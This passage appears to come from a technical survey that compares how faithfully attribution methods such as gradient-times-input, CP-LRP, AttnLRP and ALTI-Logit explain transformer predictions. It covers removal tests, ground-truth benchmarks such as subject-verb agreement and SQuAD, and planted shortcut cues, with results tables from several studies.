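Another fix is to train the model on incomplete text. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a copy of every input with 50 to 95% of its tokens removed. Average accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on reduced text rose by up to 22.9 points. Comprehensiveness fell by as much as 24 points for the same explanation method. Hase and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that unfamiliar inputs make high scores easier to reach, because it is easier to find a set of tokens whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. The drop could also partly reflect a real change in the model, which has learned to make predictions from fewer tokens.

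During fine-tuning, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar mask a random fraction, from 0 to 100%, of the tokens in half of each batch. They also compare the model's internal activations on the masked test inputs with those on masked validation data. Only models trained this way consistently passed this check. The approach suits someone about to fine-tune a classifier, but it can't validate the attribution scores of a model already in use. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues apply the same idea to pretraining with Steerling-8B.

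### Removing part of a token

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, keep the model and soften the removal. Instead of taking out whole tokens, they set a random selection of the numbers in each embedding to zero:

$$e_i' = e_i \odot m_i, \qquad m_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Each number survives with probability $q_i$. For soft comprehensiveness, $q_i = 1 - a_i$, where $a_i$ is the token's score, so important tokens lose the most. For soft sufficiency, $q_i = a_i$. If $p$ is the probability of the predicted class and $x_0$ is an input of zeros, the two measures are

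$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\max(0,\; p(x) - p(x'))}{\max(0,\; p(x) - p(x_0))}, \qquad \text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\; p(x) - p(x'))}{\max(0,\; p(x) - p(x_0))}$$

Higher is better for both. Soft removal also accounts for the sizes of the scores, whereas an ordinary test that removes the top two tokens together gives the same result whether their scores are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.5 and 0.5.

To compare the tests, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each one rated a real method's scores above random scores. The share rose from 0.394 with the ordinary version to 0.529 with the modified one for comprehensiveness, and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. These shares are low, although the ordinary versions may be better than theirs suggest, because the $\max$ in the formulas can produce ties at zero, and a tie counts against the test. The comparison also assumes that real methods are more faithful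 than random scores, which is what a removal test is meant to check.

A method that gives every token a score of 1 gets a perfect 1 on both soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency without distinguishing between tokens, because the first removes everything and the second removes nothing. To prevent this, every method's token scores must add up to the same total. The scores must also lie between 0 and 1, so the signed scores of GI and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) must be rescaled first, and the result depends on how this is done.

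### What takes the token's place

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing the same random tokens from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa. They used the loss of accuracy as a sign of how strange the model found the result:

- Setting the attention mask to zero, so that no other position can attend to the token, and substituting a mask token did best.
- Deleting the token, which shortens the text, cost RoBERTa up to 4.7 points more on SST-2 than the attention mask did.
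- Setting the embedding to zero cost BERT up to 10.5 points more on SST-2 than the mask token did.
- Averaging the predictions over plausible substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option.

When they trained models on incomplete text, the differences between the four options they retested almost disappeared. For models without this training, they recommend the attention mask or the mask token. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues had to use its end-of-sequence token, which has a meaning of its own.

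The replacement can favor one method over another even when the model handles it well. In the earlier example of an attention head with two tokens, the effect of blocking attention to the second token matches the sign of its CP-LRP score, while the effect of setting its vector to zero matches the sign of its GI score. Liu and colleagues average their results over deletion, attention masking and mask tokens. Averaging limits the influence of one unusual replacement, but it could also hide cases like this one, where the choice of replacement determines which method does better.

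The gap between the two removal orders cancels any replacement damage that depends only on how many tokens are missing, because that damage shifts both areas by the same amount. If losing "film" disrupts the model's output more than losing "very", the damage also depends on which tokens are missing and doesn't cancel.

### Words that stand in for each other

If "superb" and "brilliant" are each enough to make a classifier certain, both have LOO scores of zero. A cumulative test of LOO may then remove "the" and "film" before either of them, so the curve stays flat until late and LOO scores poorly. If methods were instead judged by their correlation with LOO, any method that gave the two words credit would score lower for doing so.

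Redundancy also limits the best possible score. Edin and colleagues show this with a model that outputs $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$, with all four inputs present. No removal order scores above 0.6 on comprehensiveness. If "and" replaces "or", so that each pair needs both inputs, the best order scores 0.925.

Redundancy across the whole dataset can mislead retraining tests. Madsen, Meade and colleagues give the example of the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Even if the original model used only "great", a model retrained without that word can learn from "liked" and perform just as well. They recompute the scores after each round of masking so that a faithful method can identify "liked" next. On an artificial task with 16 features, four of them informative and redundant with one another, recomputing the scores matched the ideal removal order, while the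 ordinary test did worse.

Recomputing also works without retraining, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar do it in their test. However, it changes what the test evaluates. A user sees one heat map, computed on the full sentence, while the recomputed ranking uses heat maps from shorter and shorter sentences. A method could therefore do well even if its original heat map left out "liked" entirely.

### Comparing scores across models

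Two linear models from Edin and colleagues show why a raw score means little by itself. Both output 1 when all four inputs are 1. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Exactly correct attributions score 0.75 on comprehensiveness and 0.50 on sufficiency for the first model, and 0.90 and 0.35 for the second. The second model looks better explained only because it relies mostly on one input.

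On short Yelp reviews, the highest AOPC that any order could reach averaged around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A result of 0.25 would be excellent for the former and poor for the latter. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared such scores across models. Their remedy is to rescale by the lowest and highest values that any order achieves on the same input:

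$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Finding the exact limits requires trying every removal order, and ten tokens can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. A beam search is much faster because it extends only the most promising partial orders. Keeping five partial orders at a time was enough on most datasets, but news articles from AG News needed 1,000. The search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text with BERT.

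Rescaling often changed which model scored higher, but rarely which method did. The rank correlation between raw and rescaled results was between 0.81 and 0.99 for methods, and as low as 0.25 for models. Rescaling is therefore usually unnecessary for comparing GI with LRP on one model, but it is needed to support a claim that LRP is more faithful on Llama than on BERT.

### Recording a logit or a probability

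Removal tests also have to choose an output to record, and this may favor methods that explain the same output. In the earlier two-class example, GI ranks token A, which raises both logits equally, first when it explains the first logit, and token B first when it explains the probability. The areas with the most relevant token removed first, where lower is better, are:

| Order of removal | Test records the first logit | Test records the probability |
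|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0.50 |

Each token ranking scores best when the removal test records the output that the ranking was computed to explain. If a paper explains logits with one method and probabilities with another, its results therefore depend on the choice of output as well as the method. Explaining the same output with every method, and recording that output in the test, removes this problem.

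Probabilities also change little when the model is confident, even if the logits change a lot. Removing "slow" from the review of the funny, moving film raises the difference in logits from 4 to 7, but the probability only from 0.982 to 0.999. Whether a method scored "slow" correctly therefore has little effect on a test that uses probabilities, as long as the words of praise are still in the review.

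### What a good curve is evidence for

If a method beats a random ranking, its ranking carries information about which tokens affect the recorded output, at least with the replacement used. Comparing against random rankings is essential because they can score well. Ali and colleagues report an AUAC of 0.664 for them on SST-2. On vision transformers, Wu and colleagues found that common removal measures did not always distinguish established methods from random scores.

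An ordinary removal curve depends on the order of the scores, not their sizes. Doubling the score of "funny" from 4 to 8 leaves A's order and curve unchanged, so a good curve can't support a claim such as "this word accounts for 40% of the prediction". Such a claim requires a test that compares the scores with measured effects, such as the agreement condition of Madsen, Ismail and colleagues.

A curve can also drop steeply because the altered input fools the model, even though much of the evidence remains. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives an example in which integrated gradients chose which pixels to remove from a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog. After the first 10% were removed, the classifier's score collapsed, but the dog still looked almost intact. The altered photograph seems to have acted like an adversarial example, an input with small changes that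 fool a model. Integrated gradients had by far the steepest initial drop in that experiment, and then its curve stalled. LRP and a method that covers patches of the image did not produce such inputs. In text, removing a few function words might have a similar effect, so it helps to read some of the altered sentences as well as the average curve.

A computer can also search directly for the tokens that score best on a removal test. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of tokens, using about 1,000 model runs per explanation, and kept the best-scoring set. On sufficiency, this beat LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered inputs, in nine of ten comparisons. If a user wants only the best removal order, searching for it is more reliable than any formula for token scores. GI and LRP approximate that order with a single backward pass, and a removal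 test can measure how far they fall short of the search.

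## What removal tests have found

Since 2022, several groups have used removal tests to compare GI with the versions of LRP, and their results conflict. GI did well on the small models tested in 2022 but has barely beaten a random ranking on most of the large language models tested since. CP-LRP performed best in some studies and AttnLRP in others.

### What each CP-LRP rule contributes

The earliest results come from Ali and colleagues, who in 2022 tested transformers on nine datasets of film reviews, tweets, dialogue, handwritten digits and molecules. One of their measures was AUAC, the average probability of the correct class as the highest-scoring tokens return first (higher is better). They also tried CP-LRP's two rules separately:

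| Scores | SST-2 reviews | IMDB reviews | Emotions in tweets | BACE molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 | 0.624 |
| GI | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| Normalization rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| Both rules (CP-LRP) | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 | 0.707 |

GI's score was three quarters of the way from a random ranking's score to CP-LRP's on SST-2, and 93% of the way on IMDB. On both datasets, it also beat every method based on attention weights. On the molecules, it was only about a quarter of the way. AU-MSE measures how much the logits change when the lowest-scoring parts are removed first, and lower is better. On this measure, GI scored 2.06 on the molecules, slightly worse than the 1.95 for random scores.

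The normalization rule accounts for nearly all of the gain on SST-2, which fits the finding that GI loses almost all of its relevance in a normalization layer. The attention rule is less reliable alone. It lowered AUAC on IMDB and, very slightly, on the molecules, and it made AU-MSE worse on three of the nine datasets. But adding it to the normalization rule improved both measures on all nine datasets. On SST-2, for example, the attention rule alone lowered AU-MSE from 2.10 to 2.02, while adding it to the normalization rule lowered AU-MSE from 1.78 to 1.56. Some of the other gains are as small as 0.001, but improvement on all nine datasets is unlikely to be due to chance. Mehri and colleagues found a similar interaction between the two corrections in a vision transformer.

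### GI on larger models

In 2024, *AttnLRP* tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on classifying IMDB reviews and on predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. The test measured the gap between the two removal orders, with GI and LRP used to explain the logits.

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models. Jantsch and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three tasks: completing factual statements, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), and judging IMDB reviews. They removed tokens by replacing their embeddings with zero vectors, then recorded the probability of the correct next token. Their overall measure is the area under the probability curve when only the highest-scoring tokens are kept, minus the area when those tokens are removed. For SQuAD and IMDB, they removed tokens only from the passage or review, not from the rest of the prompt.

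In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) tested three models that identify human cell types. Two are ordinary language models, Pythia-410M and Gemma 2 2B, which other researchers had trained further to read a cell as a list of gene names, with the most active genes first. The third, scGPT, is a transformer trained only on gene data. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues added a linear classifier to each model, attributed the logit of the predicted cell type to the input genes, and removed genes in both orders.

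The scales differ between studies, so scores are comparable only within a row, where higher is better:

| Model and data | Random | GI | Integrated gradients | Best LRP-type method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, IMDB | −0.01 | 0.12 | 1.23 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | −0.07 | 0.18 | 4.05 | 10.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 8.56 | 8.69 | 14.57 | 28.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD | 1.75 | 29.15 | 61.61 | 74.78 |
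| Llama 3.1 8B, IMDB | 1.49 | 1.69 | 11.12 | 30.17 |
| Pythia-410M, cells | 0.01 | −0.60 | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| Gemma 2 2B, cells | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 1.09 |
| scGPT, cells | −0.01 | 0.27 | −1.58 | 5.14 |

On Wikipedia, the margins of error for GI and random scores (0.13 each) overlap. On two of the three cell models, GI did worse than random, so its order was partly backward. GI clearly beat random scores only on SQuAD, where the answer depends on a short span of the passage, and even there it got less than half of the best total.

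### Why GI did well in 2022

The choice of measure doesn't explain the change in GI's results. Using probabilities might have made GI look better in 2022, because many errors barely affect the probability once the model is confident. But Jantsch and colleagues also recorded probabilities, and GI was close to random on their IMDB reviews.

The choice of replacement for removed tokens is also an unlikely explanation. Jantsch and colleagues used zero vectors, which should suit GI best because it estimates the effect of zeroing an embedding.

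The remaining possible explanation is the models themselves. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers, and each one adds normalization and attention operations in which GI loses or misdirects relevance. Jantsch and colleagues measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the explained logit, as a fraction of that logit. GI averaged 1.01, and scores that summed to zero would give 1. However, depth can't be the only factor, because GI also did poorly on scGPT, which has 12 layers, and did worse on Pythia-410M than on the larger and slightly deeper Gemma 2.

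Whether GI does well in a removal test on a given dataset may also depend on which vectors count as the input. Ali and colleagues applied GI to the vectors that enter the first layer, while Madsen, Reddy and Chandar applied signed GI to RoBERTa's word embeddings before normalization and got a worse-than-random result on SST-2.

### CP-LRP against AttnLRP

Three studies report removal gaps for both versions of LRP. The BERT results are from You and colleagues, who computed attributions for the predicted class's logit and recorded the same logit during removal. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the attention rules of CP-LRP and AttnLRP.

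| Model and data | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | AttnLRP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, IMDB | 1.72 | 2.50 | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | 7.85 | 10.93 | 39% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 6.06 | 6.19 | 2% |
| BERT, SST | 0.79 | 0.83 | 5% |
| BERT, IMDB | 6.75 | 6.36 | −6% |
| Pythia-410M, cells | 1.20 | 1.28 | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, cells | 1.09 | 0.95 | −13% |
| scGPT, cells | 4.95 | 5.14 | 4% |

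On Llama 2, AttnLRP's lead is many times the margin of error. On the other models, the two versions are within 13% of each other, and neither is consistently better.

Llama's feed-forward blocks may explain part of the difference. They multiply two vectors, which BERT's blocks don't do, and *AttnLRP* links its larger leads to models with more such operations. CP-LRP did better on Gemma 2, which also has these blocks, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues seem to have changed only the attention rule, so both versions would have treated the feed-forward blocks alike. If the feed-forward explanation is right, some of AttnLRP's lead on Llama 2 comes from its feed-forward rules rather than from sending relevance through the attention weights. Running CP-LRP's attention rule with AttnLRP's feed-forward rules on Llama 2 would test this.

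The vision result shows how much such details matter. With the ε-rule in its linear layers, CP-LRP scored only 2.53 on the vision transformer, and AttnLRP's 6.19 looks like a decisive win. But AttnLRP used a different rule in those layers, the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions in order to reduce noise. With the γ-rule, CP-LRP rose to 6.06. The change to the linear layers was therefore worth 3.53, and the remaining changes only 0.13. (The language models used the ε-rule for both versions, so this doesn't affect the Llama 2 results.)

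Jantsch and colleagues provide indirect evidence for AttnLRP on a newer model, Llama 3.1. Their comparison includes neither version of LRP, but their own method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, uses AttnLRP's softmax rule and, by default, the same shares in the attention and feed-forward blocks. The two methods should therefore produce nearly identical scores, so Layer-wise Target Propagation's totals, the highest in all three tests, are a good sign for AttnLRP as well.

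They also varied the share of relevance that goes to the values and to the matching half of the feed-forward blocks. A share of 100% corresponds to freezing the attention weights, as CP-LRP does, and the feed-forward gates. On the factual statements, shares between 50 and 70% gave the best results. This suggests that some relevance should reach the queries and keys, at least for recalling facts, though the result comes from one dataset.

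### Why agreement with leave-one-out gives a different winner

You and colleagues' correlations with LOO, for which they blocked attention to one token at a time, don't always favor the same method as their removal gaps:

| Scores | SST, correlation with LOO | SST, removal gap | IMDB, correlation with LOO | IMDB, removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
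| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out (LOO) much better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has a slightly larger removal gap. These results are compatible because LOO's own ranking has a smaller gap than either version of LRP, so a method that matched LOO perfectly would do worse than both on the removal test. On IMDB, LOO's gap is less than half of theirs.

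A single attention head shows how this can happen. Suppose the head's output is $y$ and token $i$ has the attention weight $p_i$ and the value $v_i$. If we block attention to that token, the other weights grow until they add up to 1 again, and the output falls by

$$y - y_{\setminus i} = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}\,(v_i - y)$$

CP-LRP instead gives the token a score of $p_i v_i$. If ten words of praise all have a value of 1 and receive equal attention, the output is 1, and blocking any one of them leaves it at 1. Each word's LOO score is therefore zero, while its CP-LRP score is 0.1. Long reviews probably contain many words that repeat the same judgment. LOO then ranks those words by tiny differences, which would explain both its poor removal gap on IMDB and the low correlations there.

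The formula also shows where CP-LRP can miss a large LOO effect. If a separator token gets half the attention but has a value of 0, and every other token has a value of 1, the output is 0.5. Blocking the separator raises the output to 1, so the separator's LOO score is −0.5, but CP-LRP gives it a score of 0.

The test itself may add to the differences. For IMDB, You and colleagues removed blocks of 16 neighboring tokens to save computation, but measured leave-one-out (LOO) scores for single tokens. The effect of removing a block can differ greatly from the sum of the 16 separate effects, which puts LOO at a disadvantage in the removal test. The correlation also depends on the sizes of the scores, so one hugely exaggerated score can ruin it, while in the removal test that score affects only the token's place in the order.

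You and colleagues scaled each set of scores to add up to 1 before computing the correlation. This doesn't change the correlation if the total is positive, but dividing by a negative total would reverse the sign of every score. Negative totals are possible because leave-one-out (LOO) effects are often small and partly cancel, and a reversal could make good agreement on a sentence look like bad agreement.

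### Freezing BERT's layers a few at a time

To find out where freezing attention helps, You and colleagues switched BERT's twelve layers from AttnLRP's attention rules to CP-LRP's in different combinations:

| Layers with frozen attention | SST, correlation with LOO | SST, removal gap | IMDB, correlation with LOO | IMDB, removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
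| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, freezing helped most in the middle and later layers, and freezing only the last six layers gave a higher correlation with LOO than freezing all twelve. On IMDB, by contrast, freezing the first six layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.29, while freezing the last two lowered it to 0.20. Yet freezing the last two improved the removal gap, raising it from 6.36 to 6.67.

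The SST removal gaps also vary too much to separate the two methods. The gap was 0.98 with layers 2 to 12 frozen and 0.79 with layer 1 frozen as well, a drop almost five times the 0.04 difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP. Without margins of error, AttnLRP's win on SST is best treated as a tie. The difference in correlation, 0.52 compared with 0.22, is much larger and grows fairly steadily as more layers are frozen from either end, so it looks real for this model and dataset.

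### Adding relevance for positions

Bakish and colleagues compared AttnLRP with their method, which adds relevance for positions, on Llama 2 7B and the much smaller TinyLlama, both fine-tuned on IMDB. They restored tokens from the highest score down and, in a second test, removed them from the lowest score up:

| Measure | AttnLRP | Positions only | Words and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, AUAC when restoring | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
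| Llama 2, AU-MSE when restoring | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| Llama 2, AU-MSE when removing | 6.548 | 6.823 | 6.325 |
| TinyLlama, AU-MSE when restoring | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| TinyLlama, AU-MSE when removing | 4.030 | 3.947 | 4.082 |

Bakish and colleagues' method did slightly worse than AttnLRP on the last measure, although they say it beat AttnLRP on every measure. When tokens were restored on TinyLlama, the combined method reduced AU-MSE by 39%. The 51% reduction they report for it came from using the scores from positions alone.

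On Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning, the combined method raised AUAC from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on predicting the next word of Wikipedia text. These comparisons include no random ranking, so it is hard to judge how large the gains are. In vision transformers, the method did better than AttnLRP when the least relevant parts of the image were removed first, but did worse in half of the comparisons when the most relevant parts were removed first.

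The improvement may have little to do with positions, because the method also adds up only the positive entries. When Bakish and colleagues removed this step but kept the positional relevance, AUAC on Llama 2 fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779, and AU-MSE when removing tokens rose to 7.158, also worse than AttnLRP's. They didn't test AttnLRP with only its positive entries, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from that step alone.

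The signs of the scores could also explain why AttnLRP's AU-MSE on TinyLlama was twice as high when restoring tokens as when removing them. If the restoration test ranks tokens by signed score and the removal test by absolute score, as in Ali and colleagues' experiments, then the restoration test restores all the supporting words before any of the opposing ones. The logit then overshoots its final value, which raises AU-MSE even if every sign is right. Scores that are never negative give the same order in both tests, which fits the almost equal results of 3.918 and 3.947 for scores from positions alone.

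### Who ran the tests

CP-LRP, AttnLRP, the positional method and Layer-wise Target Propagation each ranked first in the paper that introduced it. This can happen without any unfairness, because developers choose the details of a new method with test results in view, while older methods usually run as first published. The γ-rule is one such detail, and readers can see how much of AttnLRP's lead it explains only because *AttnLRP* also applied the rule to CP-LRP. Jantsch and colleagues examined different shares on the same factual statements they used in their main comparison, although they settled on an equal split that they found also worked on other tasks.

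CP-LRP and AttnLRP come out close to even on removal gaps in two studies, one by You and colleagues and one by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. Neither group was promoting a new propagation rule, but neither was entirely neutral. You and colleagues set out to examine AttnLRP's weaknesses, and Rezaei Jafari belongs to the same Berlin research institute as several developers of both methods. Neither study tested Llama, so the evidence for AttnLRP's clear win over CP-LRP on that model still comes from the paper that introduced AttnLRP.

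Who ran the tests is a weaker explanation for GI's poor results. GI's developers did not run any of these studies, so they could not choose favorable settings for it, but GI has few settings to choose. Three groups tested it on five larger or more recent models, using different data and recording different outputs. On four of the models, it performed near or below the level of a random ranking for at least one task. On the fifth, scGPT, it reached about 5% of AttnLRP's score. Abbasi and colleagues, whose own method is not a form of LRP, also found that unsigned GI did slightly worse than a random ranking on Llama 2.

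## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

Removal tests check token scores by altering the input, which can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a task where they already know which tokens should matter and checking whether those tokens get the highest scores. Yin and Neubig did this with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. But such a test measures faithfulness only if the model uses the tokens the researchers marked.

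### Finding the subject of a verb

After "The key to the cabinets", the next word should be "is", not "are", because "key" is singular, even though the nearest noun, "cabinets", is plural. Arras and colleagues built a benchmark from about 29,000 such Wikipedia sentences, each with one to four misleading nouns between the subject and the verb. They used a parser, a program that analyzes grammar, to find each verb's subject. They gave GPT-2 and Llama only the text before the verb, and BERT the whole sentence with the verb masked.

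The explained output was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the other form. The six models chose correctly in 92 to 97% of sentences, and Arras and colleagues scored only those sentences, using four metrics. Suppose a method gives the words "The key to the cabinets" scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0 and −0.3:

| Metric | What it measures | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 accuracy | Whether the subject is among the two highest scores | 1 |
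| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the subject's rank | 0.5 |
| Relevance mass | The subject's share of all positive scores | 0.42 |
| Per-token accuracy | How often the subject is positive and other words are not | 0.6 |

The top-2 accuracies were as follows:

| Scores | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT2-small | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
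| GI | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |

Gradient-times-input was near chance on GPT2-small and modestly better than chance on GPT2-XL and the Llama models. On BERT-base it scored well above chance but missed the subject in most sentences. Chance is lower for BERT because its inputs average 30 tokens, versus 11 for the other models.

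The gradient norm uses the same gradient as GI but matched AttnLRP on BERT-base, so the gradient contains useful information that GI loses when it multiplies by the embedding. Where normalization makes a vector's length almost irrelevant to the output, the gradient is nearly perpendicular to that vector, so their dot product is close to zero however large the gradient is. But the gradient norm doesn't work on every model, since it was close to chance on Llama.

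ALTI-Logit, a method that traces each layer's contribution to the logit, had the best top-2 accuracy and reciprocal rank on GPT-2. CP-LRP scored slightly higher on relevance mass for GPT-2, but still gave the subject only 37 to 41% of the positive scores. AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2. Llama's gated feed-forward blocks can't fully explain this pattern, because neither BERT nor GPT-2 has them. Arras and colleagues say they don't yet know the reason.

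The fourth metric gives a very different ranking. GI had the highest per-token accuracy on all six models, at 0.50 to 0.61, but random scores had an accuracy of 0.50. Arras and colleagues conclude that the metric is based on a bad assumption, since words other than the subject can also support the correct verb form.

### How ALTI-Logit works, and a mistake in an earlier benchmark

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, which divides credit for a logit among tokens. Each attention block adds a vector at the last position, which raises or lowers the logit. The method holds attention weights and normalization factors constant so that it can divide this change among the positions the block attended to. The vector at each of those positions is already a mixture of several tokens, so ALTI-Logit estimates each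 token's share of the mixture and divides the credit accordingly. In the paper's example, the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it gets 5 + 1 = 6.

These shares don't depend on the output being explained. If "the" and "key" each made up half of a vector, they would get equal credit, even if only "key" carried the information that the subject is singular. ALTI-Logit's token scores also omit the feed-forward blocks' contributions to the logit, because the method doesn't trace those contributions back to tokens.

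In 2023 Ferrando and colleagues ran their own agreement test, in which ALTI-Logit did better than gradient-times-input, gradient norms and removing tokens. But Arras and colleagues found that this test had marked the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even if it belonged to another verb. In "When the teachers leave, the key to the cabinets", the marked word would be "teachers" rather than "key". ALTI-Logit's average reciprocal rank on GPT2-small was about 0.60 in the faulty test and 0.81 in the corrected one. That difference is twice ALTI-Logit's lead over CP-LRP on the same model.

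### Does the model use the subject?

Even when the labels are correct, they come from grammar, not from the model. The misleading nouns help, because a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get these sentences wrong. But other words can also reveal the number. In "These keys to the cabinet", "these" is as informative as "keys". Ferrando and colleagues dropped two sets of sentences like "Many people have" for this reason. BERT has more clues because it also sees the words after the verb. If a sentence ends with "on its hook", BERT could use "its", and a method that correctly gave "its" the highest score would then lose points.

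Ferrando and colleagues have some evidence that models do use the marked words. In GPT-2 XL, these words contributed less to the logit difference when the model preferred the wrong form. However, they measured the contributions with ALTI-Logit, so this evidence holds only if that method works. A more direct check would be to change "key" to "keys" and see whether the model switches to "are". Researchers could then restrict the benchmark to sentences where it does.

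A high score on the benchmark is still evidence that the model uses the subject. Attribution methods have no access to the grammatical labels, so AttnLRP would be unlikely to pick out the subject in 88% of Llama's sentences if the subject didn't affect Llama's output. However, a method could also score well by favoring nouns or early words for some other reason. If the subject does affect the output, GI's low score on the same model probably means that GI's attributions are inaccurate. When every method scores poorly, it is harder to tell whether the methods failed or the model used other words.

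### Finding the answer in a passage

*AttnLRP* reports a similar test on SQuAD v2, a collection of questions about short passages in which the correct answer is marked. For questions that the model answered correctly, the test checks whether the highest-scoring token is part of the marked answer. It also measures overlap, which is the number of tokens that both belong to the answer and have a positive score, divided by the number that do either:

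| Scores | Mixtral 8x7B, top token | Mixtral 8x7B, overlap | Flan-T5-XL, top token | Flan-T5-XL, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| GI | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| AtMan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

AttnLRP had the best top-token accuracy of these methods on both models, though AtMan's positive scores matched the marked answer better on Mixtral. CP-LRP was nearly as good as AttnLRP on Flan-T5 but fell below GI on Mixtral. *AttnLRP* links this gap to Mixtral's extra nonlinear operations, including the softmax that routes each token to its experts.

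*AttnLRP* treats these results as evidence of plausibility, because they measure faithfulness only if the model relies on nothing but the marked answer. That assumption can't be quite right. "Who built the bridge?" and "When did the bridge open?" have different answers in the same passage, so the model must also use the question. It might even have learned the answer in training and hardly need the passage.

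The task may also favor methods that detect copying. Another tested method multiplies the last layer's attention weights by their gradients. The token it ranked highest was part of the answer for 82% of the questions given to Mixtral, but the method did worse than a random ranking in the removal test on film reviews with Llama 2. When a model copies an answer from a passage, its last attention layer may attend to the copied words.

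### Planting a cue that the model must use

Sarpong and Commey note that attribution methods with good results on automatic tests often miss the words that people mark as evidence. The methods may be wrong, or the model may rely on different words than people do. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by planting a cue in the training data, so that they know what the model relies on.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) built such tests from two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They copied some of the texts, inserted artificial tokens that appeared nowhere else, and let those tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, one token always meant class 0 and another always meant class 1. In the second, these tokens determined the label only if a third token was also present, and in the third, the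 order of two tokens determined it. The new examples increased each dataset by 20%.

They then checked that the models had learned the cues. BERT models trained on this data were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts containing the cues. Models trained only on the original data got 50%, so the rest of the text did not help predict these labels. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, which suggests the models still handled the original task normally.

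If the cue had one token, Bastings and colleagues checked whether it had the highest score. If it had two, they recorded what fraction of them were in the top two. The table gives the range over the nine combinations of dataset and cue, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network:

| Scores | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| GI | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Gradient norm | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.37 to 1.00 |
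| Integrated gradients, best baseline for BERT | 0.47 to 0.99 | 0.71 to 1.00 |
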